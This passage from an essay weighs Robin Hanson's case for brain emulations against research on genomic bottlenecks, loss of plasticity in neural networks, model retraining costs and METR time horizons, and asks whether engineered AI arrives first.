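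The bottleneck supports Hanson's high opinion of evolved design. Zador says evolution tested these rules on quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. Limited space in the genome may also have favoured general designs, as Hanson thinks limited space in the skull did. For example, the visual and auditory parts of the cortex have quite similar wiring, which suggests that evolution reused one design. But the genome could have grown, since one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours. Zador therefore suspects that a small genome is useful in itself.

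But the same arithmetic suggests that the part of a brain with no obvious substitute, the part specified by the genome, is fairly compact. The whole genome takes up less than a gigabyte, including what it specifies about livers and bones. A model with a trillion weights is over a thousand times as large. The rest of what an adult's brain contains comes from growth and a lifetime of learning, and AI can learn too.

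Compact rules can be very hard to find. A forty-digit combination fits on a scrap of paper, but a burglar trying every possibility would never open the safe. The rules may also be hard to read. *The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) compares the genome to a network that stores a compressed description of the organism, which the embryo must decode. Most traits depend on many genes, so engineers couldn't look up the rule for recognising faces in the genome.

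The rules would be worth finding because, as *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) points out, they include the mechanisms people learn with. Zador mentions a system that needed more than ten million labelled examples to learn to answer questions about pictures. A child asking a question every second, day and night, would take about four months to hear that many answers.

Zador's group tested the bottleneck idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024). A small network represented the genome and a larger one represented the brain. The small network took in labels for two neurons and output the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network for a few steps, fitted the small one to its connections, rebuilt the large one from the small one, and repeated the process.

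A small network with about 2,000 weights could specify a large one, with about 600,000, that reads handwritten digits. The rebuilt network got 94 percent of digits right before further training, compared with about 98 percent for a fully trained one. A network that sorts colour photographs into ten categories, such as cars and cats, was 76 percent accurate after 92-fold compression and without further training, compared with 89 percent when fully trained.

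So a compact set of rules can hold a skill, and people can find the rules by training, without waiting for evolution. The tasks were very simple, though, and the compression was far less than 600,000-fold. The rebuilt networks started with an advantage but learned no faster after that. Rules for reading digits slightly slowed a network that was then trained to recognise kinds of clothing. In the harder test, from photographs to house numbers, the compressed rules helped if the researchers transferred only the network's early layers. Hanson's explanation of why brains are so well organised assumes that a shortage of space reliably produces a general design, but it didn't in these tests.

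*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) treats the wiring that genes produce as highly modular, so that experience can refine a network that already works. If that is right, engineers might be able to replace parts of a brain more easily than Hanson expects.

Zador thinks that what people call general intelligence is a specialised set of human abilities, so only a machine built like a brain could match it. Similarly, an aeroplane flies faster and higher than a bird but can't dive into water to catch a fish. This conclusion would help Hanson much more than the size of the genome does. But firms don't usually need the whole set of abilities. Airlines don't need planes that can catch fish, and an employer who wants correct accounts may not care whether whatever produces them could also calm a baby.

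### Networks that stop learning

Hanson's case also depends on brains rotting more slowly than their rivals. Trained networks can rot too, even though nobody patches them by hand. They can become worse at learning as they go on learning, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This differs from forgetting, because a network can remember its old tasks and still fail to learn new ones.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on a long series of equally difficult tasks. Each task was to tell apart photographs of two kinds of thing, such as cats and houses. On early tasks, the networks got up to 88 percent of new pictures right. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a much simpler network that only adds up weighted inputs.

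The researchers also taught a network five kinds of picture, then ten, and so on up to a hundred. At each stage they compared it with a new network trained from scratch on the same kinds. The experienced network was better at first, but it began to fall behind after forty kinds, and by the end its accuracy was 5 percent lower.

In a third experiment, a simulated ant-shaped robot learned to walk by trial and reward. Every 2 million steps, the researchers changed how slippery the floor was. With a standard training method, the robot did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Even when the floor stayed the same, the robot improved for about 3 million steps, but by 20 million it could no longer learn to walk forward efficiently.

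This resembles software rot, except that the remedy is fairly simple. Dohare and colleagues reset a tiny proportion of the network's least-used units to random values at each step, and their networks kept learning for as long as the tests ran. For the robot, they also had to add a slight penalty on large weights. It may be easier to keep a network flexible than a program, because this procedure doesn't require anyone to understand the network, whereas a programmer has to understand an old program before reorganising it.

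Language models are much larger than these networks and learn from different material. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with between 5 million and 314 million weights, not counting those that store the vocabulary. They trained each model on 5 billion tokens, or pieces of words, in English and then the same amount in each of seven other languages, and repeated the cycle with new text. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how efficiently it learned, and discarded the copy.

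The models with 5 and 12 million weights got worse at learning Vietnamese straight after the first cycle. The one with 83 million got worse only after the seventh. The largest improved by more than 1.5 percent before it too began to decline. Larger models therefore decline later, but a model ten times as large lasts less than ten times as long. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found loss of plasticity in models that learned from a steady mixture of languages, and they haven't identified a single cause. Their largest model is small compared with commercial ones, so we can't tell from this how soon commercial models would decline.

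### Whether a new model is a rewrite

Companies mostly avoid the problem by fixing a model's weights before releasing it. A fixed model can't lose its ability to learn through too much training, but it goes out of date. If a user's message describes a new tax law, the model can use that information in the current conversation, but not in the next one unless someone supplies it again.

Dohare and colleagues say that when developers have a lot of new data, they most commonly discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together. This is a rewrite in the same sense as the furniture shop's new stock program, but it takes much less human work. The developers keep the training data and can usually keep much of the training program and many of the tests. The new model learns about the school district's discount from the same records as the old one did, so nobody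 has to rediscover it.

Dohare and colleagues put the cost of retraining a large language model at millions of dollars. Suppose it is $500 million, and ten million firms use the model. Each firm's share is $50, which wouldn't pay for an hour of a programmer's time. Each firm also has to check that the new model still does its work properly, and even for a small firm that could easily cost more than its $50 share of the training.

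Frequent retraining can be expensive for the developer, though. At 20 percent interest, a $500 million model that stayed in use forever would have to earn an extra $100 million a year to be worth training. If it were replaced after two years, it would have to earn about $330 million extra in each year. A developer with no competitors might therefore keep an old model for a long time.

Hanson's young ems would also start again, but they would keep what evolution built into the brain. Zador points out that training a network from scratch has to do the work of both evolution and education. Brain software therefore has an advantage when there is little data to learn from. When data is plentiful, an employer will care only about the total cost, and an em has to pay for her hardware every year.

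### Hanson's claim about generality

In *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, Hanson wrote that human brains were far more powerful and general than anything people could achieve with artificial code, however much hardware or labour they used. He pointed out that brains still earned the vast majority of wages.

Wages reflect which abilities employers can't buy more cheaply elsewhere, but they are a poor measure of how much work software does. Spreadsheet software does sums that once took rooms full of clerks, and it sells for very little because anyone can get another copy. If AI did half the world's accounting at a hundredth of what accountants charge, accountants would still receive 99 percent of what people spent on accounting.

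Hanson used to think that generality would come slowly. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that intelligence consists mainly of many tools, none fully general. He therefore expected AI to improve through many small advances and to take at least a century to reach human level. He also warned that people had been impressed by demonstrations in every earlier AI boom.

Hanson may be right that intelligence consists of many specialised tools. A language model could contain thousands of them, for law, cookery, programming and so on. But programmers didn't have to build those tools one at a time, because training produced them together. Replacing brain software could therefore cost much less than his view suggests.

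METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person would need to complete it. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from 2025. A later correction reduced the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warns that METR's tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

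A model with a horizon of 16 hours fails half the time on tasks of that length, so a firm can't hand it two days of work without checking the result. If the risk of failure were constant for each minute of work, the model would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes. METR's tasks also come mainly from software and research, and they need a clear way to tell success from failure.

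Open-ended work is harder to score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from two machine-learning projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' own researchers rejected both results. A second model did about as well on one of the questions. Two projects are a very small sample, and companies have released stronger models since, but the result fits Hanson's forecast that artificial code would handle details while brains handled the big picture.

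His stronger claim, that nothing like the brain's generality was within reach, no longer holds for written tasks that take a few hours. It could still be true of work that lasts months and has no clear test of success. If models fail at such work because they lack something evolution built into brains, ems might keep those jobs for a long time. But models may fail because developers have trained them mostly on tasks that are quick to score. In that case, more experience of long projects would help the models, and ems could provide a lot of it by running projects at a thousand times human speed.

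Hanson has become more cautious about the timing of ems than about their usefulness. The outline of his 2024 interview on The Cognitive Revolution lists a discussion of human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years and his point that chess and routine benchmarks don't predict AI's economic performance well. In August 2025, according to *Software Rot & the Economics of Code*, he discussed how AI could make programmers richer by increasing the demand for software.

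About ten years after *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson says in Info-Tech's *Robin Hanson* that there is still a vast range of possible kinds of AI, even with language models. He says ems are "not obviously the first kind of AI we're going to get", but still gives them a substantial chance of being the first to reach human level. He also expects the em future to come later than he had hoped, because he fears that our civilisation will decline first, not because of language models. He attributes this decline to large, similar cultures replacing the many small ones that used to compete.

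### If engineered AI comes first

In 2016, Hanson expected ems to arrive before human-level AI because he guessed that ems would take about a century and AI much longer. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had come in twenty years, and they typically said 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability. At that rate, reaching human ability would take 200 to 400 years. Slate Star Codex objected that he had set aside larger surveys, in which AI researchers expected human-level AI within fifty years, and had not asked neuroscientists a similar question about emulation. The review also pointed out that engineers usually build a technology before they understand the biology, as when they made cars without first making artificial muscles.

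AI now looks likely to arrive before ems, at least for office work, which is the reverse of what Hanson expected. Models already complete many tasks that take a skilled person hours, while researchers are still trying to map a whole mouse brain. The order affects more than when ems arrive, because Hanson argues in *How Does Brain Code Differ?* that a kind of software has an advantage in keeping a job if people have recently invested in using it there. It also has an advantage if the jobs around it use the same kind.

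Brain software would have both advantages if ems came first, but engineered AI will have them if it comes first. Suppose the furniture shop's suppliers, bank and delivery company all use AI by the time the first em accountant is for sale. Their systems exchange ten thousand messages an hour about prices and stock, in a format that no person has had to read. The em could learn the format, but she would need other software to keep up with the messages. The shop would have to pay to connect her to these systems, just as it once had to pay to replace its old program.

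She would also face tougher competition than in Hanson's original scenario, because she would have to be cheaper or better than the AI, not just cheaper than a human worker. In *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that if ordinary software takes most jobs first, engineers may understand the brain only after they have invested heavily in very different designs, and borrowing ideas from it may no longer be worthwhile.

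Some human institutions would probably still suit ems. In the Info-Tech interview, Hanson says he expects language, law, trade and money to last indefinitely, and he wants AI to share them with people. But language models learn from human writing and can already use ordinary speech and email, so these institutions would give ems little protection from AI competition.

Hanson now calls AI our descendants even when it isn't a copy of anyone, because it inherits some of its features from us. By that standard, language models are already part of the human legacy. In 2016 he was more concerned with how long the future would contain things like typical humans, and a model that has learned to write like a person does much less to address that concern. People may still want emulation for other reasons, such as living on after their bodies fail. Ems could then exist in large numbers without doing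 much of the world's work, and someone would have to pay for their computers.
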